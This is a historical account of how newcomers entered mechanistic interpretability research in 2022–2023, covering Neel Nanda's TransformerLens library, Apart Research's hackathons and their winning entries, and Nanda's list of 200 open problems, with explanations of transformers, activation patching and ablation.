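# ARENA, MATS, interpretability hackathons and the TransformerLens exercises

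## TransformerLens and the state of interpretability training in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, consists of many millions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusted until the model became good at continuing text. Nobody wrote down the procedure that the finished network follows, so researchers try to recover it, much as an engineer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. On AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Neel Nanda explained the work with this comparison, which is common in the field. Nanda worked on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic before he went independent, and he appears in nearly every part of this history.

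From late 2022, newcomers to the field typically began by loading a small model in a notebook with TransformerLens, Nanda's open-source Python library, then reproducing a known result and trying to extend it. Three organisations helped spread this practice. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons in which small teams produce a short piece of AI safety research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp with free online material that teaches the programming side of AI safety through exercises. MATS pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with established ones for mentored research.

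### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind GPT-2 and most language models since. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. During training, the network processes a great deal of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

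What happens between the tokens and the logits is mostly addition. The network looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers, in the smallest GPT-2) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. This is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. If *x* is the stream as it enters a layer of GPT-2 small, the layer does two things:

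- attention: *y* = *x* + (output of head 1) + … + (output of head 12)
- neurons: new *x* = *y* + MLP(*y*)

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. After twelve such layers, the network rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each head computes three small vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview for The Inside View, Nanda explained that the query represents the kind of information a position needs, the key represents the kind it can offer, and the value represents the information itself. The head multiplies the query at the current position by the key at that position and each earlier one, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension,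 and applies softmax to get weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Because the head doesn't use later positions, information can only move forwards through the text.

The weights form the head's attention pattern, which is easy to plot but also easy to read too much into. Nanda pointed out on AXRP that by layer 10, the residual stream at a word's position may have almost nothing to do with that word, because earlier heads have already moved other information there. And since the weights must sum to one, an inactive head often puts its weight on the first token. A beginner who feeds in "The cat sat on the mat" might wrongly conclude that "The" is important to several heads.

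A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable task. To measure how well a model does such a task, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the score for the correct next token minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Under softmax, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a logit difference of 3 means that the model gives the correct token about twenty times the probability of the wrong one.

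Around the turn of 2023 Nanda counted three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he wanted at least twenty.

### What an outsider had to work with

Most known circuits came from a few groups. Chris Olah and his collaborators had found circuits in image models at OpenAI. Olah then led the work at Anthropic that found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences with two people in them, a task called indirect object identification. Academics also contributed, including David Bau and Kevin Meng, who traced how models recall facts, but the field was tiny. An interviewer on The Inside View suggested that five people had been working on it when Nanda got interested. Nanda agreed, and put the number in 2023 at 30 to 50. These were offhand estimates,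 though nobody seems to have thought the true figure was in the hundreds.

Nanda's path into the field illustrates the normal route at the time. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in about 2020, spent a year on internships at three alignment organisations where, by his account, nothing clicked, and then got an offer to work under Olah, the founder of the field. Apprenticeships like this work very well, but there are few of them.

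Anthropic's researchers also had better tools. Nelson Elhage and Olah had built Garcon, an internal system for looking inside models. Nanda missed it after he left and tried to do research alone. He writes in the TransformerLens README that he was "extremely frustrated" by the state of open-source tooling. There was good free software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals.

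Outsiders could already inspect a model's internals, but doing so was inconvenient. PyTorch, the standard framework for this kind of programming, lets a user attach a function (a "hook") to a layer to read or alter whatever passes through. But a popular version of GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values of all twelve heads in a layer in one large multiplication. To get the query of a single head, a user had to find the right layer, split its output into queries, keys and values, and then split the queries by head. Another model might arrange these differently. Outsiders each wrote their own code for this, and then had to work out whether a strange result was a discovery or an indexing mistake.

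Nanda responded with a library called EasyTransformer. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the library's GitHub repository to 26 August 2022. Nanda most likely renamed the library TransformerLens within the next five months. An early release page, PyPI's *TransformerLens*, describes version 1.0.0 as "formerly known as EasyTransformer" and warns that some older code will no longer run. A tutorial by StefanHex, a participant in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, also uses the new name, and its change log has an entry for 27 January 2023.

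Nanda designed TransformerLens in response to this frustration. On the PyPI page he says that he wanted to keep the gap between an idea for an experiment and its result as small as possible, so that research would "feel like play". He wrote a single transformer implementation that could load many slightly different GPT-style models, so code that examined one model would work on another once the user changed the model's name in one line. This made the implementation itself hard to read, and Nanda referred curious readers to a separate, cleaner version of GPT-2 that he had written for teaching.

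TransformerLens did not satisfy everyone. In *nice-hooks*, BorisTheBrave (2023) reports joining an interpretability hackathon that spring, having to leave halfway through, and being struck by "how bad the tooling is in this area". The experience led BorisTheBrave to write another library for reading activations, eight months after Nanda had published TransformerLens.

### Save everything, then change one thing

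An activation is a number or vector that a network computes internally while processing an input. The later exercises consist almost entirely of two operations on activations.

One line of TransformerLens code runs the model on some text and saves all of its intermediate activations. It returns the logits and a dictionary, called the cache, that holds the residual stream before and after each layer, every attention pattern, and every head's queries, keys and values. Each activation has a name, and its dimensions are in a fixed order, so the user can look up the key of head 3 in layer 0 at the sixth token and get 64 numbers.

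The second is to run the model again with one of those activations changed. The user writes a short function and names the point in the computation where it should run. The library calls the function there and passes its output to the rest of the network.

StefanHex's tutorial has a good small example, in which GPT-2 small continues the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" with "Hart". To find where the network holds the surname, one first runs the model on the same prompt with "Carroll" in place of "Hart" and saves all the activations. One then runs the original prompt, but replaces the residual stream just after layer 6 (counting from zero), at the position of the surname, with the vector from the Carroll run. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the model now gives "Carroll" a higher probability than "Hart". The two prompts differ only in the surname, so the stream at that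 layer and position must have carried information about it that the prediction depended on.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test whether this changes the output. Repeating it for every layer and position, and colouring a grid by the logit differences, gives a map of where the information is and when it moves. The terminology was still unsettled in early 2023. StefanHex thought that "activation patching" was becoming the term for copying in either direction, with "resampling ablation" for putting corrupted activations into the original run and "causal tracing" for the reverse.

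Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for instance by replacing it with zero or an average, to see what changes. It is simpler than patching because it needs no second sentence, but StefanHex rarely used the zero and average versions because they can "mess up your model". They may give later layers inputs unlike any those layers have received before. If the model then fails, the component may have mattered, or the unusual input may have caused the failure. A patch from a similar sentence uses a value the network actually produces, so the result is easier to interpret.

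This is easy to get wrong in small ways. The two sentences must have the same number of tokens, or their positions won't line up. A hook added by hand stays in place until the user removes it, and if left there it spoils the next experiment without warning. The library has a function that attaches hooks for one run only, which StefanHex uses in practice. None of this takes much mathematics, and a patient programmer can learn it in a few days.

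### Why a small model and a free GPU were enough

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads. Its weights take up roughly half a gigabyte, which fits easily on the free graphics processor (GPU) available through Google Colab, a service for running notebooks in a browser. The experiments need no training, only repeated runs on short sentences. For a prompt of twelve tokens, a full map over layers and positions takes 144 runs, and one run per head takes another 144, all of which a GPU can finish quickly.

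In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for one of Apart's hackathons, Nanda told beginners to copy his demonstration notebook into Colab and warned them not to get involved in technical setup. But one reader of StefanHex's tutorial kept running out of GPU memory on Colab and posted a rewritten notebook to avoid the problem.

GPT-2 small may even have been larger than ideal for learning. StefanHex found that its processing of the surname was spread across several layers, and switched halfway through the tutorial to a two-layer model, where the results were much clearer.

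The case that small models were enough for science rested largely on induction heads. Anthropic's researchers first found these in two-layer models with no neurons, then in every model they checked, up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later said he had seen them in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. This was a strong result, but it concerned only one circuit. Nanda conceded on AXRP that the tasks people had solved were neat, algorithmic ones, and that the evidence was consistent with the methods failing beyond some threshold of difficulty. A beginner with a free GPU could do real work on GPT-2, but that work might not transfer to the models people were worried about.

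### The courses of 2022

There was little formal teaching, and most of it covered machine learning in general. The best-known course was MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which Redwood Research ran in Berkeley in January 2022 and again that summer. For three weeks, participants programmed in pairs, building networks such as transformers from basic parts before moving on to more advanced topics, including interpretability. The course brought people close to research quickly. Nanda, for example, credits Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and some MLAB participants with one hypothesis about why networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly. But places were limited, and participants had to be in Berkeley.

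Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, put his deep learning curriculum on GitHub in 2022. It lists topics, with readings and programming exercises, for people who want to work on aligning large language models. It starts with transformers and has a chapter on interpretability. The curriculum is free and demanding, and is meant for students who can keep going without a teacher. ARENA later drew on both MLAB and Hilton's curriculum.

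The papers were also hard. Nanda thought most people did not understand *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Anthropic paper he had helped write, which introduced most of the field's basic concepts. One evening he recorded himself in a call booth, talking through the paper until three in the morning. Several people told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they heard the recording.

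He also thought that people were needlessly frightened. Nanda and Smith write in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills the work requires. They were recruiting, so the claim should be discounted somewhat, but the two operations above support it as far as programming is concerned. Choosing a good research question is harder, and the courses of 2022 gave little practice in it. Redwood tried to provide some that winter with REMIX, a research sprint in which participants looked for new circuits, but this too was for people Redwood had selected. Someone who finished Hilton's exercises at home in the autumn of 2022 could build a transformer but still had no obvious first project.

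## Apart Research's interpretability hackathons from November 2022

Apart Research's hackathons gave participants a deadline, a team and some code to copy. Apart had already run a weekend hackathon on language models in the autumn of 2022. Esben Kran of Apart worked with Nanda on the next one, held from 11 to 13 November, and chose interpretability as the subject. Anyone could enter, including people who couldn't program.

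### The first weekend

Nanda opened the event on Friday evening with a 90-minute talk on mechanistic interpretability, using TransformerLens, which he still called EasyTransformer. Teams of one to six people then had about 42 hours, until early Sunday afternoon, to write a short report. They met online in GatherTown or at local sites in London, Paris, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Apart Research supplied project ideas and starter notebooks, and still keeps a set of interpretability templates on its GitHub page. Few people probably worked the whole 42 hours, since participants in the earlier hackathon had averaged 17 and Apart encouraged people to come even if they were free for only part of the weekend.

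Participants then rated one another's reports on interpretability, novelty, generality, reproducibility and relevance to AI safety, which counted double. Everyone had to rate five assigned reports before choosing others to rate, which made it harder for friends to vote each other up. Nanda and Kran made the final choice.

The organisers counted 147 signups and 25 entries from about 70 people, and gave out $2,200 in prizes. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, the event's page on the games site itch.io, shows 217 reviews. Each review contained five scores, which accounts for the 1,085 ratings the organisers reported. The entries averaged just under nine reviews each, which is quite good for work finished a few hours before.

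Twenty-eight people answered the exit survey. Their average stated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. It's hard to conclude much from this. The 28 were about 40% of the people who submitted something and 19% of those who signed up, and people who had enjoyed the weekend were probably more likely to answer. Their average also started above 50%, so many of them were already on their way into the field. Seven people moving up 30 points each would produce the whole rise, even if the other 21 didn't change their answers. There was no comparison group, and the answers people gave on Sunday evening didn't commit them to anything. The survey after the earlier hackathon had also found a rise, so people may simply give higher estimates after a weekend they enjoyed.

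The entries are better evidence.

### A neuron, and a correction

Researchers often guess what a neuron does by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Nanda had built a website, Neuroscope, that shows the top 20 such texts for every neuron in several small models. But these texts can be a thousand tokens long, and most of the words are irrelevant to the neuron. Alex Foote, one of the four winners, worked on this problem.

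Foote wrote a program that took the core sentence from such a text and removed words while the neuron's activation stayed similar. He called the result a minimal activating example. The program then used BERT, an older language model that is good at filling in blanks, to replace each remaining word with likely substitutes, and measured the activation again. One neuron's activation reached 2.90 on markup that labels a figure in a scientific paper, with an identifier such as "bjc201156f1". The activation fell to 0.04 without the full stop and bracket before the identifier, and to 0.02 when the word "thumb" replaced the identifier. Someone reading only the raw texts might have concluded that the neuron responded to scientific papers in general.

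Nanda thought this was "a really awesome project" and offered to help turn it into a usable tool. He also found a mistake in Foote's method, which pruned and replaced words on both sides of the activation's peak. Information in GPT-2-style models only moves forwards, so later tokens can't affect a neuron's activation on an earlier one, and Nanda called the changes after the peak "totally meaningless". In Foote's own example, several changes to the characters after the identifier left the activation at exactly 2.90, most likely because the peak came earlier.

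This is an easy mistake for a newcomer to make, particularly one who knows BERT, which reads text in both directions. The code runs without an error, and the unchanged activation seems to show that the neuron is insensitive to the later words. A starter notebook can make it easier to extract an activation, but the user still has to know what that activation could depend on, which Foote learned from an expert who read his report.

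He used the correction. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, developed the method into a tool that begins by dropping every sentence after the token with the highest activation. It then cuts away everything before that token and adds earlier tokens back, one at a time, until the neuron recovers at least half of its original activation. To find out which of the remaining tokens matter, the tool masks each in turn and computes

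importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked) / (original activation)

A token gets an importance of 1 if removing it stops the neuron from activating, and about 0 if it is irrelevant. BERT suggests replacements for the important tokens, and the tool combines all the sequences that still activate the neuron into a branching graph. The graph can predict where the neuron will activate in new text, so a researcher can check the explanation by comparing these predictions with the neuron's actual activations.

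Six months after the weekend project, a second paper, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), applied the method to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model. This took about 48 hours on a single Tesla T4, a modest GPU that Colab has long offered for free. The results were decent in the early layers and poor in the later ones. The graphs' F1 score, which combines the share of predicted firings that are real with the share of real firings that are predicted, averaged 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. A simple table of which tokens had ever activated the neuron scored 0.53 and 0.27. The test used only texts from each neuron's top 20, so it gives little evidence of how well the graphs predict weaker activations.

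*Neuron to Graph* doesn't mention the hackathon in its acknowledgements, so the evidence for the link is the shared author and method. But few people would independently prune a top-activating text and then vary it with BERT, and Apart Research describes the code as "including input pruning and diversification", which is nearly the title of Foote's entry.

### Loud facts

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates tested Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for editing facts stored in a model. ROME changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that, for example, the model places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Its inventors had checked whether such edits left other facts unchanged, with good results.

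The team found that the edits did not extend to related facts but did affect unrelated text. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome did not place it in Italy, yet mentioning the Louvre could make the model output "Rome" in unrelated sentences. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", it continued with "Rome". The team called this the problem of loud facts and proposed a stricter measure, Specificity+, to detect it.

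Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) state in the acknowledgements of *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that they ran the first versions of their experiments during the hackathon weekend. CounterFact, the benchmark that ROME's inventors used, contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, each with test prompts about related subjects. If an edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, a test prompt might be "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the edited model passes if it still gives French a higher probability than English. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' only change was to put the edited statement in front of the test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, passed. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the edit over several layers, and fine-tuning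 here is a simple baseline that retrains one layer within limits.

| Model | Original test | With the edit in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also gets worse, since any model tends to repeat a word it has just seen, so the useful comparison is with the unedited model in the same column. On the original test, ROME was 4 points behind the unedited model, which looks harmless. With the edit in front, it was 30 points behind, and fine-tuning, which had looked no better than ROME, was now clearly ahead of it.

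The pass mark only compares two words, however, and an edit might disturb all the others. The paper therefore added a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the unedited model, *P*, and those of the edited one, *P\**:

sum over all tokens *w* of *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) / *P\**(*w*))

This is zero if the edit changes nothing. Putting the edited statement in front raised it about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but less than twofold for fine-tuning.

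This seems to be the strongest result from the first hackathon. It exposed a flaw in how people measured a respected method, and it needed no new theory. The problem has persisted. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that ROME-edited models wrongly gave the edited answer in over half of the test cases when the edited subject appeared in the context. The measurements are also still in dispute. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) checked another standard dataset against a Llama 3 model and found that only about a third of the test items matched the model's knowledge before any edit, which makes the dataset a poor test of whether edits preserve that knowledge.

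### Backup heads and Connect Four

The third winning team, Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil, studied an oddity that Redwood Research had noticed in its work on indirect object identification. When researchers ablate the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had been doing little start copying it instead. The team disabled heads in several ways to check that this was not an artefact of replacing their outputs with zeros, which can upset later layers, and found similar backup behaviour each time. It also found backups for the backups, which Nanda thought hilarious and the most exciting part. He wanted to know why the backup heads respond at all, which the entry did not explain.

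The question matters because a component will look unimportant under ablation if another can take over its role. *The Hydra Effect* later described this behaviour in large language models, where a later layer of attention heads appeared to take over when the researchers ablated an earlier one. It cites Redwood's paper for the behaviour, so the hackathon entry probably did not influence it.

The fourth winner was a team of six who trained a network to play Connect Four. Mathematicians have solved the game, so there are known rules for perfect play, and the team looked for those rules in the network's activations. They used TCAV, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates examples of a human concept from other examples. The team said it had detected both simple and complex concepts and that this helped its members beat the network. The project seems to have won for its promise,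 since Nanda liked the idea of using a solved game but wrote that the team didn't seem to have made much progress and that TCAV might just be a messy technique.

Nanda's library was one popular option among several in November 2022, and at most half of these winners depended on it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built their evaluation on MEMIT's code, and the Connect Four network wasn't a language model. The backup-head team probably did use EasyTransformer, since Nanda had designed it for this kind of model and intervention. Foote's case is less clear, because Nanda suggested integrating the method into EasyTransformer as a next step, and the first follow-up paper used TransformerLens. Other entries looked at image networks, game-playing agents and OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper.

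### The second weekend, January 2023

By January, the standard route into the field was much clearer for newcomers. Apart and Nanda ran another hackathon from 20 to 22 January, specifically on mechanistic interpretability, with 11 local sites, 15 projects and another $2,200 in prizes. Nanda wrote his quickstart guide for this event. He thought a weekend was too short to learn the prerequisites properly, so he advised participants to copy his demonstration notebook, pick a problem from his new list of 200 and look things up when they got stuck. Those who didn't want to program much could browse Neuroscope and guess what neurons did. He warned that the bar for entry, though lower than elsewhere in alignment, was "still far from zero".

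Joseph Miller, an alignment research engineer, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, entered from London and produced the best-known project. They asked what makes GPT-2 predict "an" instead of "a". The choice depends on the next word, which the model hasn't written yet. GPT-2 Small rarely predicted "an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large. That model predicts "an" after "I climbed the apple tree and picked", but "a" if the tree is a lemon tree. They ran it on both prompts and patched activations from one run into the other, first layer by layer and then neuron by neuron.

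A single neuron turned out to be crucial. Its output weights closely matched the model's vector for the token "an", so when the neuron fires, it directly raises that token's score. Miller and Neo then used the same kind of match to look for other neurons that predict one particular token. In their 11 February post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, they acknowledge that they had not fully answered the original question, because they still couldn't explain how the model predicts that an apple is coming.

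Nanda was surprised that patching single neurons worked at all, and asked how many things they had tried. This was a fair question, because someone who tests fifty behaviours will eventually find a tidy one. They later said on the forum that this was the first thing they had looked at. Nanda also corrected their ablation method, which flipped the sign of the neuron's activation. This type of neuron never produces strongly negative values, so flipping it may break the model in ways unrelated to "an". Foote made the same sort of error, and in both cases the software ran a meaningless or misleading intervention as readily as a good one.

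Chris Mathwin was one of the participants who came back. In November he looked for the indirect object identification circuit in another GPT-2-sized model, which is close to pure replication. In January he and Guillaume Corlouer won a prize for finding a new circuit, the one GPT-2 small uses to choose between "he" and "she". They used an automatic circuit-finding tool and Nanda's demonstration notebook. Their circuit recovered 65% of the model's performance with only 5% of the model's combinations of head and token position. Nanda suspected that the 5% figure made the result look better than it was, since most words in the sentence were irrelevant and excluding them was no achievement. But he also said this was the kind of work he had hoped the hackathon would produce.

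The participant scores from January deserve little trust. *The Start of Investigating a 1-Layer SoLU Model*, by jakub151, came fifth for novelty based on only two ratings. StefanHex's *Trafo Mech Int on the web!*, a web app that drew interpretability plots, came first for reproducibility based on five. The judges' written comments were far more useful to the entrants than either ranking. StefanHex's tutorial appeared on 24 January, right after the event, and has probably helped more beginners than any of the winning entries.

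### What winning led to

At least two of the 25 entries in November led to papers, which is a respectable rate for a weekend, but the hackathon alone didn't produce them. Kran, one of the two judges, co-wrote Foote's papers and Hoelscher-Obermaier's, as did Fazl Barez, whom the organisers had thanked for helping with the event. Nanda, the other judge, co-wrote Foote's papers, and Hoelscher-Obermaier's team thanked him for discussions. The winners therefore got several months of work with experienced people, which was more valuable than the prize money. The hackathon seems to have served partly as a way to select people for the field's scarce apprenticeships.

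The hackathons' effect on careers is easiest to see at Apart itself. Foote and Hoelscher-Obermaier both gave Apart as their affiliation in their 2023 papers. The *Apart Research* page on LessWrong, a forum popular in AI safety, lists Neo and Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-authors of a later post on detecting adversarial attacks. So a third-year undergraduate and a November winner were both still doing interpretability research more than a year later. Miller's case is weaker evidence because he already had a job in alignment when he entered. Nobody can say what these people would have done without the hackathons, and someone willing to spend a weekend studying neurons in GPT-2 may well have found another way into the field.

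The hackathons also attracted people who had never entered one. One software developer who had no experience with transformers missed an interpretability weekend and suggested using a later one to study by replicating one of the entries. The preparation list included the EasyTransformer repository and a recording of Nanda coding live. The aim was to learn, and any new result would be a bonus.

### From interpretability to security

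Apart intended from the start to run events on other topics besides interpretability. Its hackathon on testing AI systems in December 2022, between the two weekends with Nanda, drew 34 participants and 11 projects. A hackathon on overseeing AI systems followed in February 2023. The organisers announced a second general interpretability hackathon for April, probably the one BorisTheBrave had to leave halfway through.

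After that, the hackathons moved away from the insides of models. In November 2023 Apart ran one on evaluations, which test what a model can or will do. The winning team recorded its meetings for a podcast, and the readings listed for the first episode, *HACKATHON* (2024), include papers on model-written tests and on overseeing AI in areas where results are hard to measure. LessWrong posts from 2024 describe sprints on AI and democracy and on computational mechanics, a mathematical approach to prediction that bears on interpretability. Posts from 2025 cover subjects as distant as the robustness of models trained on genomes. Apart still supported interpretability research, with posts in 2023 and 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for breaking activations into readable parts. The posts don't show how many people attended the later sprints or who funded them.

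By May 2026, Apart Research was describing its sprints as weekend events "for AI security and governance". Its interpretability starter templates were still at the top of its GitHub page, alongside the code for Foote's neuron graphs and a repository called "specificityplus".

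## The list of 200 concrete open problems, December 2022

Nanda had published the problems he recommended at the January hackathon a few weeks before the event. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a sequence of eleven posts: a guide to getting started, an introduction, and one post on each of nine research areas. He wrote it mainly for newcomers who didn't know where to begin. He argued that the field was young enough for them to find interesting questions nobody had tried to answer, often in models small enough to run for free.

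Each of the nine posts explains why its area matters, gives research advice, links to papers and code, and then lists problems. Nanda marked the ones that excited him most and rated problems for difficulty:

- A: a good problem for a beginner, who might need a few days to two weeks after some preparation
- B: possible for a beginner, but likely to take several weeks
- C: harder or vaguer, and perhaps two or three months' work for an intern
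- D: an ambitious idea that someone would first have to turn into a project

Some ratings are ranges, such as B–C, and he warned that the time estimates were very rough.

### The nine areas

The list has many more than the 200 problems in its title. A reader called Kunvar later put them into a shared table on Coda, a site for online documents, called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The table has 339 rows, partly because some follow-up questions have their own rows. It reduces each difficulty range to a single letter, with 64 problems rated A, 169 rated B, 91 rated C and 15 rated D. By those ratings, a beginner could attempt more than two-thirds of them.

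*Card View for COP*, a page of the same Coda document, gives the number of problems in each area.

| Area | Problems | Rated A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | Reverse-engineer one neuron in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in real models | 38 | 5 | How does a model complete a three-letter acronym? |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | How does a small transformer sort a list? |
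| Superposition | 45 | 6 | How does an induction head store which of 50,000 tokens it is copying in 64 dimensions? |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Why does a model learn each digit of five-digit addition suddenly? |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | When does activation patching mislead? |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Does activation patching work on the image classifier Inception? |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | Interpret a small agent that plays Pong |
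| Learned features | 63 | 25 | Find neurons that distinguish the two meanings of "bat" |

In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other somewhat. Reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding it for the results of its actions.

Over a third of the A-rated problems are in the last area. Many of these needed little more than Neuroscope and some new text to test a guess on. However, one problem, about merging the weights of separately trained networks, is rated C–D in Nanda's post but A in the table, so a beginner who sorted the table by difficulty could have picked it for their first two weeks.

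The advice and code differed by area. Studying how circuits form during training requires checkpoints, copies of a network saved along the way, and few beginners could afford to train a language model to get them. Nanda pointed them to his own toy models, with about 200 checkpoints each, and to ten GPT-2 models from Stanford, with 600 each. To see whether induction heads appear suddenly, a beginner could write analysis code for a two-layer model, then run it on other models by changing the model's name.

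He also warned that the choice of measure could make a change look more sudden than it was. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises steadily from 10% to 60%. Its accuracy on that question stays at zero until the right answer becomes the most likely one, then jumps to one. Plotting training time on a logarithmic scale also makes changes look sharper. Nanda recommended trying both continuous and all-or-nothing measures, trying both linear and logarithmic axes, repeating the training with several random seeds, and understanding the finished model before studying how it developed.

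Some of the area's motivation was speculative. On AXRP, Nanda suggested that networks might contain "vestigial organs", machinery that was useful early in training until a later algorithm replaced it. He knew of no concrete example but said he would be very surprised if there weren't any.

### Concrete Steps to Get Started

The first post in the sequence, "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability", tells beginners what to learn before they attempt research. Nanda gave each of its four steps a test, so that readers would know when to stop studying and move on:

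1. Learn basic machine learning, and write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits.
2. Learn how a transformer works, and write GPT-2 in a template notebook that tests the code.
3. Learn TransformerLens, and work through a tutorial until about 80% of the solutions make sense.
4. Learn the field's main concepts, and read his explainer until most of it is easy to follow.

When a reader asked how long this would take, Nanda guessed 10–40 hours for the first step, 10–20 for each of the next two and 5–20 for the last, for a total of 35–100 hours. He was reluctant to put the figures in the guide because people who took longer might feel bad.

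Nanda wanted beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with models. He thought they tended to study too much general machine learning, and told them to move on when in doubt and come back if they noticed a gap. He compressed this guide into the quickstart for the January hackathon.

After the four steps, the guide offers three routes: reproduce and extend a paper, work on a problem from the list, or read around the field. Nanda considered the list the least gentle route and advised anyone overwhelmed by it to start with a paper instead. Working from a paper leads naturally into research, because the beginner loads the paper's model, checks the main claims, and then tries the same experiment on another model, where the result may be unknown.

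Neel Nanda advised newcomers who chose to work from the list to pick a problem rated A or B that seemed really easy, because newcomers usually misjudge badly what is easy. If they couldn't decide, they could try five problems for a day or two each. He also told them to stay with models of up to about 2 billion parameters, since using a model that doesn't fit on one GPU involves a lot of work from which they would learn nothing about interpretability.

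### A beginner's problem: sorting a list

Problem 3.1, rated A, asks how a transformer sorts a list of fixed length. The beginner trains a tiny model on sequences such as

START 4 6 2 9 MID 2 4 6 9

and then works out how it produces the numbers after MID.

Nanda's own work on modular addition was the precedent for this area. He had trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. He found that the network represented each number as a rotation around a circle and combined rotations with trigonometric identities such as

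cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. A full turn of the circle returns to the start, which takes care of the remainder. Deleting the parts of the computation that should not matter under this explanation could even improve the model's performance.

The guide recommends editing the code in Nanda's Exploratory Analysis Demo. That notebook examines GPT-2 small, so someone working on sorting could reuse its code for saving and plotting activations but would have to add code to train a new model.

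A sensible first guess is that a single attention head does the sorting. After the model has written 4, the next number should be the smallest one in the list that is greater than 4. The head could find that number by giving it the highest attention score, then copy it to the output. Ignoring position, the queries and keys in a one-layer model depend only on the tokens, so the beginner can compute the score for every pair of current token *t* and list number *n* without running the model. With the numbers 0 to 49, this gives a 50 × 50 grid. If the guess is right, each row should have low scores up to *n* = *t*, a peak at *t* + 1, and a steady decline after that. The row for MID should decline from the start, since the first output is the smallest number in the list. A second grid, showing how much attending to each number raises every number's logit, should be highest on the diagonal.

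A good answer would also predict the model's mistakes. If this explanation is right, the model should make the most mistakes when the next two numbers are close together, such as 31 and 32, because their scores will be similar. The beginner should also remove everything else in the network and check that the model still sorts.

A beginner could get all of this working and still claim too much. In the list 2 2 4 9, the right answer after the first 2 is another 2, but the rule above gives 4. This case never arises if the model is trained only on lists without repeats, so the beginner would have explained something simpler than sorting. If the lists contain four different single digits, there are only 210 possible answers, and the model might have memorised them. Training with another random seed could also produce a different algorithm. Nanda thought the most common mistake of junior researchers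 was to give an elaborate explanation of something that had a simple one, and told them to look for evidence against their idea by making many small changes to the input.

One reader published a repository for this problem called "one-attention-head-is-all-you-need", so they seem to have reached the same kind of answer.

### Who took up the problems

Jay Bailey wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty, so in March 2023 he made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has one column for finished work and another where people can say they are working on a problem, preferably with a date. He hoped this would help them find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Kunvar's Coda table added filters and a column for people who wanted help.

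The earliest count of the results comes from a small play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). When the market opened on 20 July 2023, the tables listed existing work for 12 problems, which is 6% of 200, or under 4% of the 339 rows. Traders later expected the share to be 23% at the start of 2025.

Bailey's sheet had more entries by September 2025. About 19 of its first 98 problems had a link to existing work. The share was probably smaller for the other 241, since eleven of the twelve sign-ups in the Coda table are in the first four areas. Kunvar made five of the twelve sign-ups, so the table wasn't introducing many strangers to each other.

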